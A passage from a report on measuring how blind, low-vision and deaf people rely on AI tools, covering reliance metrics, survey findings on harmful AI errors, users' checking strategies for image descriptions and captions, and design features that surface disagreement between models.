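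The number of outputs treated correctly is misleading in a different way, because it ignores the stakes. The person who accepts everything gets the highest score, but if a right answer saves 10 minutes, she does best only when a wrong one wastes less than 40. Above 40, the selective user does best, not counting the time he spends checking. The random user does not do best in either case.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two sources of loss that such a total combines. They compare each user with an ideal user who accepts the same share of outputs but chooses them as well as possible. Reliance loss comes from accepting too many or too few outputs, and discrimination loss comes from accepting the wrong ones. If every error can be identified, the random user's loss is all discrimination loss, because an ideal user accepting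 90 outputs would take the 90 right ones. The person who accepts everything has only reliance loss, because an ideal user who also accepted everything would do no better.

These losses require different kinds of help. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. They found that participants accepted the advice too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but this caused little of the loss. Most of it came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

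A single score is not enough to measure reliance, because it can improve without any sign that people have become better at spotting the AI's errors. In the experiments in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

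An ordinary record also contains few errors. The selective user caught 5 of 10, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate at which he catches errors runs from about 19% to 81%. If a tool is right 90% of the time, an assessor would need about 500 outputs to see 50 errors.

### Measures that start with the person's own answer

A person who accepts an AI's output may not have relied on it, because they might have reached the same answer alone. Researchers therefore often ask for the person's answer first, then show the AI's advice and let them revise their answer.

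Take a hard-of-hearing man who follows conversations with captions. A tester reads out 100 numbers. After each one, the man states what he heard, looks at the caption and gives a final answer. The results, again invented, are as follows:

| First answer and caption | Cases | He ends up with the caption |
|---|---|---|
| They agree (both wrong in 3 cases) | 60 | 60 |
| He is wrong and the caption is right | 24 | 18 |
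| He is right and the caption is wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Both are wrong, with different numbers | 6 | 3 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives the formulas for the usual measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI, here 85 of 100. It overstates his reliance on the captions, because in 60 of those cases he had already heard the same number. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which he switched to the captions' answer, here 25 of 40, or 62.5%. It measures influence better, but it counts good and bad switches alike.

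Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two further measures that separate them. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to correct advice after starting with a wrong answer. For this man it is 18 of 24, or 75%. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong, here 6 of 10, or 60%. A perfect score on both would be 100%.

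Schemmer and colleagues tried these measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, participants adopted right advice in only 29.6% of the cases where they had first been wrong (relative AI reliance), but they kept 71.9% of their right answers when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance). Underreliance was the bigger problem, which the switch fraction alone could not have shown. When the AI highlighted the words behind its judgement, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed.

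Improving one of these scores can worsen the other, so reporting only one can mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

For quantities on a scale, researchers can use the weight of advice:

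weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

If a woman with low vision thinks her oven is set to 180 degrees, the app reads it as 220, and she settles on 200, she has moved 20 of the 40 degrees toward the app's answer, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The measure doesn't reflect whether the advice was right. It also makes little sense for many assistive tasks, such as finding out whether a label reads 100 mg or 200 mg, where a compromise of 150 is certainly wrong.

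Anyone comparing studies has to check how each one defines its terms. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely appropriately on AI advice. Thirteen reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. Ten measured relative AI reliance, nine measured relative self-reliance and one measured the weight of advice. Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field has not agreed on a common set of measures. Their own review also uses two definitions of overreliance. Its main table counts any acceptance of wrong advice, but its appendix counts only cases where someone switched from a right first answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, as a share of all disagreements. The man with captions accepted 10 of 19 wrong captions, so his overreliance is 53% by the table's definition but 10% (4 of 40) by the appendix's.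 The appendix also inverts the formula for the weight of advice.

The review gives little direct guidance on assistive AI. Twenty of the 22 experiments used people without special expertise, mostly crowd workers recruited online, and none of the tasks the review lists was assistive. The tasks included recognising birds, approving loans and judging film reviews, which participants could at least attempt without AI.

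### When the user has no first answer

A blind man reading an unfamiliar medicine label has no basis for an answer until he hears the app's. A tester could make him guess first, but the resulting scores would be meaningless. Suppose he guesses 100 doses, gets them all wrong, and then accepts all of the app's answers, 10 of which are wrong. His relative AI reliance is 100%, because he switched to the app's answer every time it was right. His relative self-reliance cannot be calculated, because none of his initial guesses were right. He therefore gets a perfect score on the only measure the tester can calculate, even though he accepted all 10 of the app's errors.

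His switch fraction would also be 100%, as it would be for anyone in his position who used the app. His weight of advice would depend on an arbitrary guess. Guo and colleagues' method has the same problem, since it assumes that people can make their own prediction. It also expresses losses as a share of the improvement possible from combining the person's judgement with the AI's. If the blind man has no information about which answers are wrong, no improvement is possible and the calculation would divide by zero.

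Users often have some idea of the answer already. Someone who bought only tomato soup has a good idea of what a can contains, and a person with some hearing may catch half a sentence. These measures can work in such cases, but an assessor can't assume the results hold for tasks where the user has no such knowledge. *More Than Just Access* (2026), an interview study of blind and low-vision people, observes that they have the least basis for judging an answer when their own judgement matters most. A test limited to tasks where they have a first answer would leave out those moments.

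The difficulty is different with AAC users. A woman who chooses among predicted sentences knows what she wants to say, so she does have a first answer. But if she had to type it before seeing the predictions, they would no longer save her time, and she would not be using the device in the normal way.

Asking people to answer before they see the computer's verdict may change how much they rely on it. In the camouflaged-soldier experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, students who had to answer first mostly preferred their own answers to the computer's. In another of their studies, students saw the verdict first. Their error rate was 0.27 when the computer was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so following bad advice was a bigger problem than ignoring good advice. The researchers think the order made the difference. That is plausible, but the studies also measured reliance in different ways,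 so they can't show that the order was the cause.

### What to record instead

An assessor can observe what a user does even if the user had no answer before seeing the AI's. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. The distinction is useful because someone can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still act on a mistake.

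For each important use of the tool, the record needs to show whether and how the user checked the answer, what she did next, and what the right answer was. A sighted or hearing helper can determine the right answer later from a saved photograph or recording.

Suppose a blind man and his helper go through 200 saved label readings, 180 right and 20 wrong. He had checked 12 of the wrong ones and caught the error in 9. He acted on the other 3 and on the 8 he hadn't checked, so his overreliance rate is 11 of 20, or 55%. The details are more useful than the rate. The share of errors his checks catch, d, is about 75%, and the app's accuracy on his labels, p, is 90%. He can use these rough figures in the formula instead of guesses. If the 8 unchecked errors were all on soup cans, he has little reason to change. If the 3 errors his checks missed were on medicine labels, he needs a better check, because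 using the same one more often would not be enough.

A high overreliance rate may reflect a system whose errors users cannot detect, rather than poor judgement. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of 3D modelling by blind and low-vision people, attributes missed errors to systems that give users no accessible way to detect them.

*Alignment Debt* (2025) surveyed AI users about whether they checked outputs and how many sources they consulted when they did. These questions are easy to add to an interview, but people may misremember how often they check, and they may count three apps that share a model as three separate sources. Asking people about trust is also a poor substitute for observing their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation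 was only 0.425, which means that stated willingness accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

Reliance is harder to measure with language models, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Older experiments recorded whether a person accepted or rejected one label. A language model may give a paragraph that is partly right, and the user may believe half of it or ask three more questions before acting. They recommend following the whole exchange, counting follow-up questions and visits to sources, and measuring how much of a suggested text the person keeps. This last measure suits AAC, where software can compare the prediction with the sentence the user finally speaks. But a user may leave a sentence unchanged because it is exactly what she meant or because it is close enough,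 so someone still has to ask her.

The same review suggests planting known errors in controlled studies, which avoids the wait for rare mistakes. In a practice session, a helper can play a blind user 40 recorded descriptions, 20 of them wrong, and see which ones she questions. She should agree to this beforehand, and nobody should plant an error in anything she might act on. She may be more alert than usual during the test, especially if half the descriptions are wrong, so the result is probably closer to her best performance than to her everyday one.

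Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by outcomes, so that someone overrelies if she relies on the model and does not achieve what she wanted. This works for tasks with no single right answer, such as planning a journey. But it counts bad luck as overreliance and misses dangerous habits that have not yet caused harm. An assessor should record outcomes alongside users' checks and actions.

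Tools that give warnings need an additional record because users act on their silence as well as their alerts. A deaf woman whose phone listens for the smoke alarm can act on a false alert or wrongly assume that a quiet phone means there is no fire. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) call responding to an alert "compliance" and depending on silence "reliance". They had student pilots steer a cursor while an imperfect system warned of approaching aircraft. When the system gave more false alarms and fewer misses, the pilots complied less but steered better. A single figure for how often the deaf woman "follows" her phone would hide such a change. The record should show how often she responds when the phone alerts her and whether she still checks the cooker when it doesn't.

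A record of an AI tool's outputs leaves out the tasks for which someone never used it. Participants interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues often used AI where they already had a sense of the right answer, and avoided visual tasks that were hard to verify and likely to go wrong. Their records might show few accepted errors and almost no underreliance, even if AI could have helped with some of the tasks they avoided. An assessor can find those tasks only by asking what the person needed to know in a given week and how they found out.

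## How blind and deaf users check AI output and what they miss

Few people record the answers they accepted and the mistakes they later discovered. Without such a record, an assessor has to start from research on other blind and deaf users, including how they check answers and how many errors they miss.

### Errors that users say hurt them

Between July and October 2025, the non-profit American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 US adults who used AI at least occasionally. Of these, 1,070 had a disability or health condition and 665 had none (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Quagmire*). Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed the answers about image description and captions, including whether an AI mistake had ever hurt the respondent.

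| Group | Number of users | Reported a harmful mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Image description: blind and low-vision users | 290 | 21% |
| Image description: sighted users | 332 | 9% |
| Captions: deaf and hard-of-hearing users | 54 | 24% |
| Captions: hearing users with other disabilities | 473 | 12% |
| Captions: nondisabled users | 315 | 4% |

(Hanuschock and Silverman print 15% for hearing users with other disabilities, but their own counts, 57 of 473, give 12%.)

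Some of these gaps may come from heavier use. Of the blind and low-vision users, 51% used image description at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. People who use it more often have more chances to encounter a harmful description, so the figures don't show that any single description is riskier for a blind person. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest two other reasons: blind users cannot look at the original, and some use the tools for higher-stakes tasks, such as reading medical or financial documents.

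One respondent asked an app how to use a tube of skin medication and heard "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Another used AI to fill in tax forms and would have filed serious mistakes if a person had not checked the forms. Both cases appear among the harms even though both people caught the error in time, so the 21% includes some near misses. It also leaves out mistakes that nobody discovered.

The deaf and hard-of-hearing figure is less certain because it comes from 13 of 54 people, so the true share could plausibly be between about 15% and 37%. The whole sample was also unusual because about 72% had at least a bachelor's degree, 84% had a job, and the survey did not include people who had given up on AI altogether.

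Disabled users were somewhat more likely than nondisabled users to call image descriptions "mostly accurate" (59% against 52%), but less likely to say the same of captions (50% against 59%). The caption ratings are weak evidence about whether deaf people notice errors, because 473 of the 527 disabled caption users could hear. Some of the high ratings for descriptions may well come from blind people overlooking errors. Blind people may also rate descriptions higher because they value rough ones that a sighted person would find useless.

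### Ways of checking a description

Alharbi and colleagues asked 26 people in autumn 2023 how they decided whether to believe an app. All of them used such apps daily or weekly, and all but one were totally blind, though some could perceive light. Everyone used Seeing AI, but only seven used the newer Be My AI. Later studies found that users of newer tools used much the same methods.

The easiest check is whether the answer makes sense. A user who hears a web address ending in "dot corn" knows that it ends in "dot com", and one interviewee described making such corrections without thinking. In *Say It My Way*, for which 11 blind people used Be My AI for ten days, a woman heard that her bag of salad had expired in February 2024 and knew it couldn't be that old.

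This check misses any error that sounds reasonable. Some participants in the same study accepted wrong descriptions of microwave control panels and washing machine knobs, where one order of buttons is as believable as another. Language models may have made the check weaker, though none of these studies compared the same person's success with old and new tools. Older text recognition often garbled words, but one user reported that Be My AI, when describing the bottles in a bar, named brands that the bar did not sell. The user caught the error only because they knew the bar well, and years of practice at decoding garbled words such as "dot corn" would not have helped.

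Checking by touch, sound or smell is almost as quick and involves nobody else. When an app suggested that a package was an ice pop or an ice cream bar, one of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees could feel three corn cobs under the cellophane. Another knew from the fabric that a shirt was the lavender one, not the light blue one the app had named. But the user has to know the object already, and users cannot tell two tins of the same size apart or read a printed date by touch.

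Taking another photograph helps when the first one was poor. In *Say It My Way*, a common problem was that the picture left out the necessary information or showed it illegibly, and taking more pictures solved 66% of these cases. One of the six people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) usually took three or four pictures from different angles: "If it says 'bottle' three times, then I believe it." Doing this for every object takes time, and users may have to listen to a new description after each picture. In the ten-day study, the app's replies in a typical exchange totalled 160 words.

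Three matching answers can also share the same mistake. Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday Uncertainty*, describe how this happened to a blind member of their team. He asked Be My AI about a radiator's control panel, then switched the buttons on and off and reworded his questions to check whether its answers reflected the changes. He learned that many details were wrong only when he asked his partner. For example, the app had described the power button as green when it was not lit. If careful tests can still mislead a blind accessibility researcher, an ordinary user has little reason to trust an answer just because two or three photographs produce it.

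A second app can give a different answer without showing which, if either, is right. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees photographed a room, got "clock" from one app and "hat" from another, and wondered whether the object was either. Another doubted Be My AI's description of the buttons on a grill but could not check it with Seeing AI because the buttons had symbols instead of words.

It is usually better to check with a source that works differently. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants scans the barcode on a tin before asking for a description. A barcode scanner looks up the product number in a database instead of guessing from the picture on the label. But it cannot give the expiry date, and the database may not include the product. An interviewee in the earlier study spent about six minutes finding the barcode on an item from a Mexican grocery, and then Seeing AI did not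 recognise it. A school employee had an easier way to check the extension number that Be My AI read out for an office phone. The employee dialled it and reached the school counsellor, so a single mistaken call showed that the number was wrong.

Some users also question the app's answers. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a participant in *Say It My Way* asked, "Does the price actually say $69.99?" The app then gave the correct price, but the researchers could not tell whether it had examined the picture again or simply repeated the participant's suggestion. The app does not always accept suggestions, and it kept calling another user's white cane a hiking pole after the user suggested the right answer. A neutral question, such as "What is the price?", is safer because it does not suggest an answer for the app to repeat.

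Experienced users advise beginners to try an app on familiar things first, where a mistake will do no harm. This teaches them about the app but doesn't check any particular answer they get later, and what they learn may not apply to unfamiliar things. A blind man who tried an AI map of a place he knew found it close to his memory, then asked, "can I count on this for a place I don't know?" He could not know that from one successful trial. A model may also change between the trial and the time a user relies on it, and one of Tang and colleagues' interviewees felt that the models were changing almost daily.

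Asking a sighted person is the strongest check for most visual questions. It can also stop the user from rejecting a correct answer. One teacher doubted Be My AI's description of a vending machine in the staff room, having worked for years in schools without one, but a colleague confirmed that it was there. Asking someone means waiting, requesting a favour and losing privacy. People make mistakes too, but *More Than Just Access* points out that a relative who misreads a label can admit to being unsure or look again.

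A sighted helper can only check the answers that a user brings to them. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees looks for help when "twinging that something's not right". Most of these methods are likewise used only when the user suspects an error, though some people apply them routinely. How well they work therefore depends on how often a wrong answer makes the user suspicious.

### How many errors people find

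Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, tested whether blind and low-vision people could tell when a phone app misidentified an object. Over video calls, 12 participants used the app to identify 15 groceries, having heard the full list of items beforehand. They picked up and photographed one item at a time. If the app said "Don't know", they tried again. Once it gave a name, they said whether the name was right and how certain they were. Everyone went through the 15 items twice.

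The app was right 76% of the time. Participants found 49% of its errors on average, even though looking for errors was their only task.

| The app's answer | The participant's judgement | Average number out of 30 | Certain or very certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 21.8 | 90% |
| Wrong | Accepted | 3.7 | 84% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 3.2 | 76% |
| Right | Rejected | 0.8 | 40% |

Participants were about as certain of the wrong answers they accepted as of the right ones. By these averages, about 14% of all accepted answers were wrong, and so were about 14% of the accepted answers that participants felt certain about. A person who asks for help only when in doubt would therefore miss most of these errors.

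Their suspicions were much more accurate. When participants rejected an answer, it was wrong about four times out of five. They rejected fewer than 4% of right answers, so they showed very little underreliance. But half of the errors aroused no suspicion. In the formula for when checking is worthwhile, this would put the share of errors caught at about 0.5, well below the 0.9 in the soup example.

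The task was hard because many of the items felt alike. Coke and Diet Coke, for example, come in the same can. One woman noticed a mistake only when the app called both of her cans of sparkling water apricot, because she knew one was mango. Chicken broth was easier to tell from diced tomatoes because it sloshes.

Most participants did not realise how much they had missed. Eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify. Hong and Kacorri also interviewed them about the apps they used at home, covering 20 pairings of a person with an app. In six pairings, the person reported never encountering an error, and in nine, the person never checked the results. "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know," one woman said. If an assessor asks whether an app makes mistakes, a user who misses its errors will answer "no", just as a user with a reliable app would.

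A study of twelve people using one specially built app cannot give a general figure. The app also named single objects, whereas current tools produce whole paragraphs, and Hong and Kacorri suspect that errors in longer descriptions are harder to find. They also cite an earlier experiment in which blind and sighted listeners missed more than half of speech recognition errors when they had no text to look at. This suggests that the difficulty comes partly from having only one source of information, whether or not the listener is blind.

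In *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026) gave 14 blind and low-vision people a map to explore with a finger on a laptop trackpad. A conversational AI answered questions about the places they touched. Eight people used a finger to check something the AI had told them. For example, one heard that a market lay to the east and moved her finger east until the trackpad announced it.

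Five participants got an answer that contradicted what they had felt or remembered, and four kept their own view. This was often good judgement, but not always. One man rejected an answer that a store existed only online, because he had shopped in it. Another participant misunderstood a correct direction and rejected it because it seemed to conflict with what she knew from walking in the area. Liu and colleagues did not count the errors that participants missed, and neither did the interview studies, so there is still no result comparable to Hong and Kacorri's for a current model.

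### How trust changes with experience

New users often trust the app at first. A woman in *Say It My Way* who had never used this kind of tool said she had no problem trusting AI, given the results she was seeing. Another participant trusted the text the app read from packages because "the app would not invent information", though language models sometimes do.

With practice, people learn where a tool tends to fail. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees discovered that text recognition did badly on colourful packaging, but only by comparing results with a sighted partner. A blind person who practises alone learns mostly from the mistakes she can detect. Yet 92% of the people in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, disabled or not, had learned to use AI by playing with it on their own.

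Hong and Kacorri's second round fits this explanation. The researchers do not report telling participants which of their judgements had been right, and participants got no better at finding errors. They found 46%, compared with 51% in the first round, a difference that could easily be chance. They decided faster, in about 4 seconds instead of 7, and felt less certain, partly because the app had given some items a new name.

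Many users also learn to check more carefully when a mistake would do more harm. "If it's medicine, I am not going to trust the AI 100%," one of Sakib and colleagues' participants said, but she did not care whether a can held Coke or Pepsi. This is sensible, and it follows from the formula for when checking is worthwhile. But she has to know the stakes before she hears the answer, as *More Than Just Access* notes. Misidentifying a soup is usually a small nuisance, but it can be dangerous if a dinner guest has a nut allergy.

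Sakib and colleagues argue that the strategy will be harder to follow with AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own. A mistake in step 2 of 10 can affect every later step, and calling a human volunteer doesn't help once the agent has sent a message or paid for an order. But they interviewed people about descriptions and did not test any agents.

When an answer seems wrong, many blind users suspect their own photograph. "If I don't give it a good picture," another of Sakib and colleagues' participants said, "it can't tell me what it is." An interviewee in Alharbi and colleagues' study wondered whether the inaccuracy was "more my picture taking skills". They are often right, as the success of second photographs in *Say It My Way* shows. But if the picture was fine and the model made something up, the user works on her camera technique and never learns that the app invents answers,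 so her trust in it stays too high. Sakib and colleagues call this a self-blame bias, but six interviews cannot show how common it is or how often the blame is misplaced.

An assessor can go through a few failed photographs with the user to find out whether the way she took them caused the failures. If the label is sharp and fully in view, the assessor should tell her that she was not at fault.

### Navigation errors and putting the device away

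In 2017, Abdolrahmani and colleagues asked blind people which errors they would accept from a navigation aid. According to a summary by Alharbi and colleagues, the answer depended on the consequences. People could accept low-risk errors, such as those they could correct with their usual mobility skills. They would not accept errors that exposed them to embarrassment or stigma, such as being sent into the wrong public toilet. To avoid such errors, they would ask a sighted person or rely on their own mobility skills.

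An error's size in metres is a poor guide to whether a user will tolerate it. Stopping three metres short of a lift is a small problem for someone with a cane, but entering the wrong toilet because the aid was one door off could make them stop using it in public. A maker who reports only the average distance error would miss this difference.

Some of Liu and colleagues' respondents said they would put the device away after an error without working out whether it was at fault. In a busy corridor, that may be the best decision, because attention is scarce and a cane still works. But the user then learns nothing about when the aid fails, and may never use it again because of a single unexplained error. These answers describe how people expected to react, not observed cases of people abandoning a device.

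Participants in *Say It My Way* were likewise more cautious about navigation than about other tasks. One would not use the app on the street because it would distract her from her surroundings. Another described looking for a door as trial and error with her cane, wondering, "did the app tell me correctly, did I do something wrong?" A user who walks towards a door soon finds out whether the direction was right, but can't check a label that way. Participants checked text less often than directions or descriptions, and generally believed it if it matched what they expected. A user may therefore give up an app for navigation but keep it for labels, even if it is less accurate on labels, because those errors are harder to notice.

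### Skilled sceptics or trusting users?

Researchers disagree about how to describe blind users of AI. Tang and colleagues, who interviewed 20 of them in 2024, describe them as having long practice at handling unreliable information from machines, websites and sighted helpers. One man was about to microwave a package that Seeing AI had identified as a hot pie, but he checked first and found it was macaroni cheese. Another asked Google's Gemini about US national strategy documents, expecting about half of its links to be wrong or dead, and used the answer only as a source of search terms. The answer contained errors, but he was not overreliant, because he never relied on the parts that were wrong.

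Other work suggests that blind users can trust AI too much. Hong and Kacorri cite a study by MacLeod and colleagues in which blind people believed automatic captions for social media pictures even when the captions made no sense. *Beyond Being Accurate* cites research in which blind users sometimes treated AI as more authoritative than it is. Tang and colleagues reply that distrust has become more common as people have learned about the limits of AI.

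Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. People can tell an interviewer only about errors they noticed, so interviews produce many accounts of caught errors but hardly any of missed ones. Most interviewees are also regular users, and several studies recruited them through organisations of blind people. These studies show that users can catch errors, but not how often they do. Experiments can count missed errors, but participants come to no harm if they confuse Coke with Diet Coke, and they may be more careful with their own medicine.

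Blind users seem fairly good at deciding which tasks to give an app but much worse at telling which of its answers are wrong, a distinction that makes the findings easier to reconcile. In Lee and See's terms, their trust has high functional specificity but poor resolution. Choosing tasks well can make up for missing errors as long as users keep the app to tasks where an undetected error does little harm. This fails when a seemingly trivial task turns out to matter, or when the app is the only help available.

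The second case may be common. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven focus groups with 20 disabled people, many of whom were sceptical of generative AI but kept using it out of necessity. Noticing a mistake does not always reduce trust, either. The man who knew the store existed kept trusting the AI map and compared its error to an ordinary glitch in Google Maps. Another participant in that study "didn't even consider" whether he trusted it.

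Testing a user on both abilities is more useful than deciding which description fits them. An assessor can ask which tasks the user would never give the app, then count how many planted errors they catch in a practice session. A user who sets sensible limits but misses half the errors needs help detecting them, and telling them to be more sceptical in general would probably only make them reject more correct answers.

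### How deaf people check captions

A deaf person reading captions often has more evidence than a blind person listening to a description. She may be able to see the speaker's lips and expression, read the slides, or hear part of the sentence. But speech continues while she puzzles over a line, so she may miss the next one.

Some errors are easier to spot from context than others. *Empowering the Deaf and Hard of Hearing Community* (2024) lists typical errors, including confusing "two" with "too" and replacing "SQL", a database language, with "sequel". A reader can usually work out which "two" the speaker meant. "Sequel" is harder for someone who does not know the subject, and a person who has never heard the two words may not realise that they sound alike. A wrong date gives the reader no clue that it is wrong. One respondent in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey saw the wrong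 date for a citizenship ceremony in AI captions.

Errors can also harm the speaker. Another respondent saw captions attribute a racial slur to a coworker who hadn't said one. The respondent knew the caption was wrong, but a deaf colleague with no other evidence might have believed it.

In live conversation, the reader can ask the speaker to repeat something, but that means interrupting, and she may already have had to ask for captions. Of the deaf and hard-of-hearing people in the survey who used captions daily, 47% had to request them or set them up at least half the time. Repeating the same words may also produce the same mistake, especially if an accent or a similar-sounding word caused it. Asking the speaker to rephrase, or to write down a number, gives the reader new evidence of what was said.

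Recorded video, which 85% of the deaf and hard-of-hearing caption users watched with AI captions, lets viewers pause and reread, but the caption stays the same each time. *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (2024) describes earlier research in which users preferred transcripts for technical vocabulary because they had more time to read. The extra time helps with difficult terms, but rereading a caption or transcript doesn't reveal a wrong term that seems plausible.

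Delay can weaken checks that depend on watching the speaker. At 150 words a minute, a ten-second delay puts captions 25 words behind the speaker's lips, so a viewer can hardly compare the two. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) reports a test in which deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers rated clips from live television, where the original captions lagged 7 to 12 seconds behind the sound. The researchers also showed the television captions in time with the sound, and automatic captions with no delay or a delay of about two seconds. Delay, especially the long delays typical of television, significantly affected viewers' experience.

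Viewers rated the television captions and the automatic ones about equally. Standard accuracy measures, including the word error rate, matched viewers' ratings moderately to very well for television captions, but much less well for automatic captions. A good accuracy score is therefore weak evidence that deaf viewers will like automatic captions. Viewers' ratings can also mislead, because someone who cannot hear the programme may rate a fluent but wrong caption highly.

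Many deaf people treat automatic captions as only a starting point, according to *Empowering the Deaf and Hard of Hearing Community*. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 67% of disabled caption users thought human captions were better than AI captions, though most of them could hear. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a compromise in which people edit automatic captions during a live event. Deaf and hard-of-hearing readers rated the corrected text positively for understandability. Someone who can hear checks every line and catches errors that the reader would never suspect, but people must be available for the whole event.

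Alharbi and colleagues describe research by Huang and colleagues in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people asked hearing people they trusted whether an alert from a sound-recognition tool was false. As with a sighted helper, this checks only the alerts users ask about. They would not learn of a doorbell that the phone failed to detect unless the hearing person happened to mention it.

None of these caption studies counted how many errors deaf readers noticed, so they offer no figure comparable to Hong and Kacorri's 49%. An assessor can roughly estimate the share one user notices with two short captioned recordings, one on a subject she knows and one on a subject she doesn't. A hearing helper first compares the captions with the speech and notes every error that changes the meaning. The user then watches at normal speed and marks any words she doubts. If she finds most of the errors in the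 familiar recording but few in the other, her need for a human captioner or a written summary is greatest when the subject is new to her, such as at a first appointment with a specialist.

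## Choosing design features that make errors noticeable

Blind and deaf users mostly check an answer when something about it seems wrong, so they miss errors that seem right. Designers can build a check into the tool or give users a reason to doubt particular answers. If a feature makes users doubt right answers as much as wrong ones, they lose useful information and still can't pick out the errors. A good trial therefore reports separately how people treat right and wrong output, but few trials do.

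### Showing where several answers disagree

Some blind people already run a photograph through several apps and compare the results. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel built a prototype that automates this comparison. It sends the same picture and question three times to each of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Another model then splits the nine descriptions into single facts and groups those about the same thing.

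The prototype can present the result in three ways:

- a list of all nine descriptions
- one merged description that joins the alternatives with "or", so that a coffee table has a marble or glass or wood top
- a summary of what the models agreed on, where they disagreed, and which details only one of them mentioned

Fifteen blind and low-vision screen reader users, all with experience of AI descriptions, tried it. The researchers chose nine difficult pictures. Some were blurred or badly framed, some required skills that models lack, such as reading a complicated map, and some called for an opinion. Participants had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything in the description that was false, speculative or a matter of opinion. Each participant got a single description for three pictures, the list for three, and the merged description with the summary for three.

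| | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions and irrelevant comments | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Average reliability rating, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The paper's headline result is that people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims. This compares totals of 118 and 24, which include claims flagged by mistake. The number of false claims correctly flagged rose ninefold, but participants also had more false claims to find in nine descriptions than in one. The counts don't show what share of the errors participants caught, and they can't be compared with the 49% in Hong and Kacorri's experiment.

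The fall in the reliability rating, from 5.78 to 3.93, does not by itself show better calibration. Participants rated each response as a whole, so they may have lost trust in the correct claims too. Excluding opinions and irrelevant comments, 22% of flags were mistaken with a single description, 20% with the list, and 13% with the merged description and summary. Participants became much more suspicious without becoming less accurate, but they did doubt more correct claims than before. One woman flagged a correct figure for Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. Models describing a crowded picture pick out different details, so a detail that appears only once may still be correct.

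The choice of pictures also matters. Before the test, participants rated AI descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7, but they rated individual descriptions of the trial's unusually difficult pictures at 5.78. Those descriptions probably deserved a lower rating. The trial did not include easy pictures, for which the same drop in ratings would mostly be a loss.

Disagreement can also tell a user what to check. One man heard two models' descriptions of a medicine bottle, one with a square shape and the other with a rounded one. He said that if he were holding the bottle, he could feel which description was right, and he would then think less of the model that got it wrong. With a single description, he would have had no reason to pay attention to the shape.

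The main drawback is listening time. Thirteen of the 15 participants found the list too much to process, because a screen reader reads the descriptions one after another and the listener has to remember the earlier ones. Nine descriptions of 80 words each would take almost two and a half minutes at 300 words a minute. Eleven participants ranked the summary first. It is quicker, but a model writes it and could leave out an important difference. Participants disagreed about how they wanted to hear the level of support for each claim. Five wanted the names of the models, four wanted percentages, two wanted phrases such as "well-supported" and four wanted nothing, so this should be a setting.

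### When agreement misleads

A summary of disagreements between models doesn't reveal the errors they all share. Suppose three models each misread 10% of labels. If their errors are independent, all three misread the same label 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or once in 1,000 labels. If they all fail on the same labels, such as those with dose numbers on curved bottles, all three are wrong on one label in 10.

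A user needs to know how often the models are wrong when they agree. The figures here assume three models that are each wrong on 10% of labels and, as a worst case, give the same wrong answer whenever they fail together. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 72.9% of labels and wrong on 0.1%, so about 1 unanimous answer in 730 is wrong. If they all fail on the same labels, 1 unanimous answer in 10 is wrong, the same error rate as using one model.

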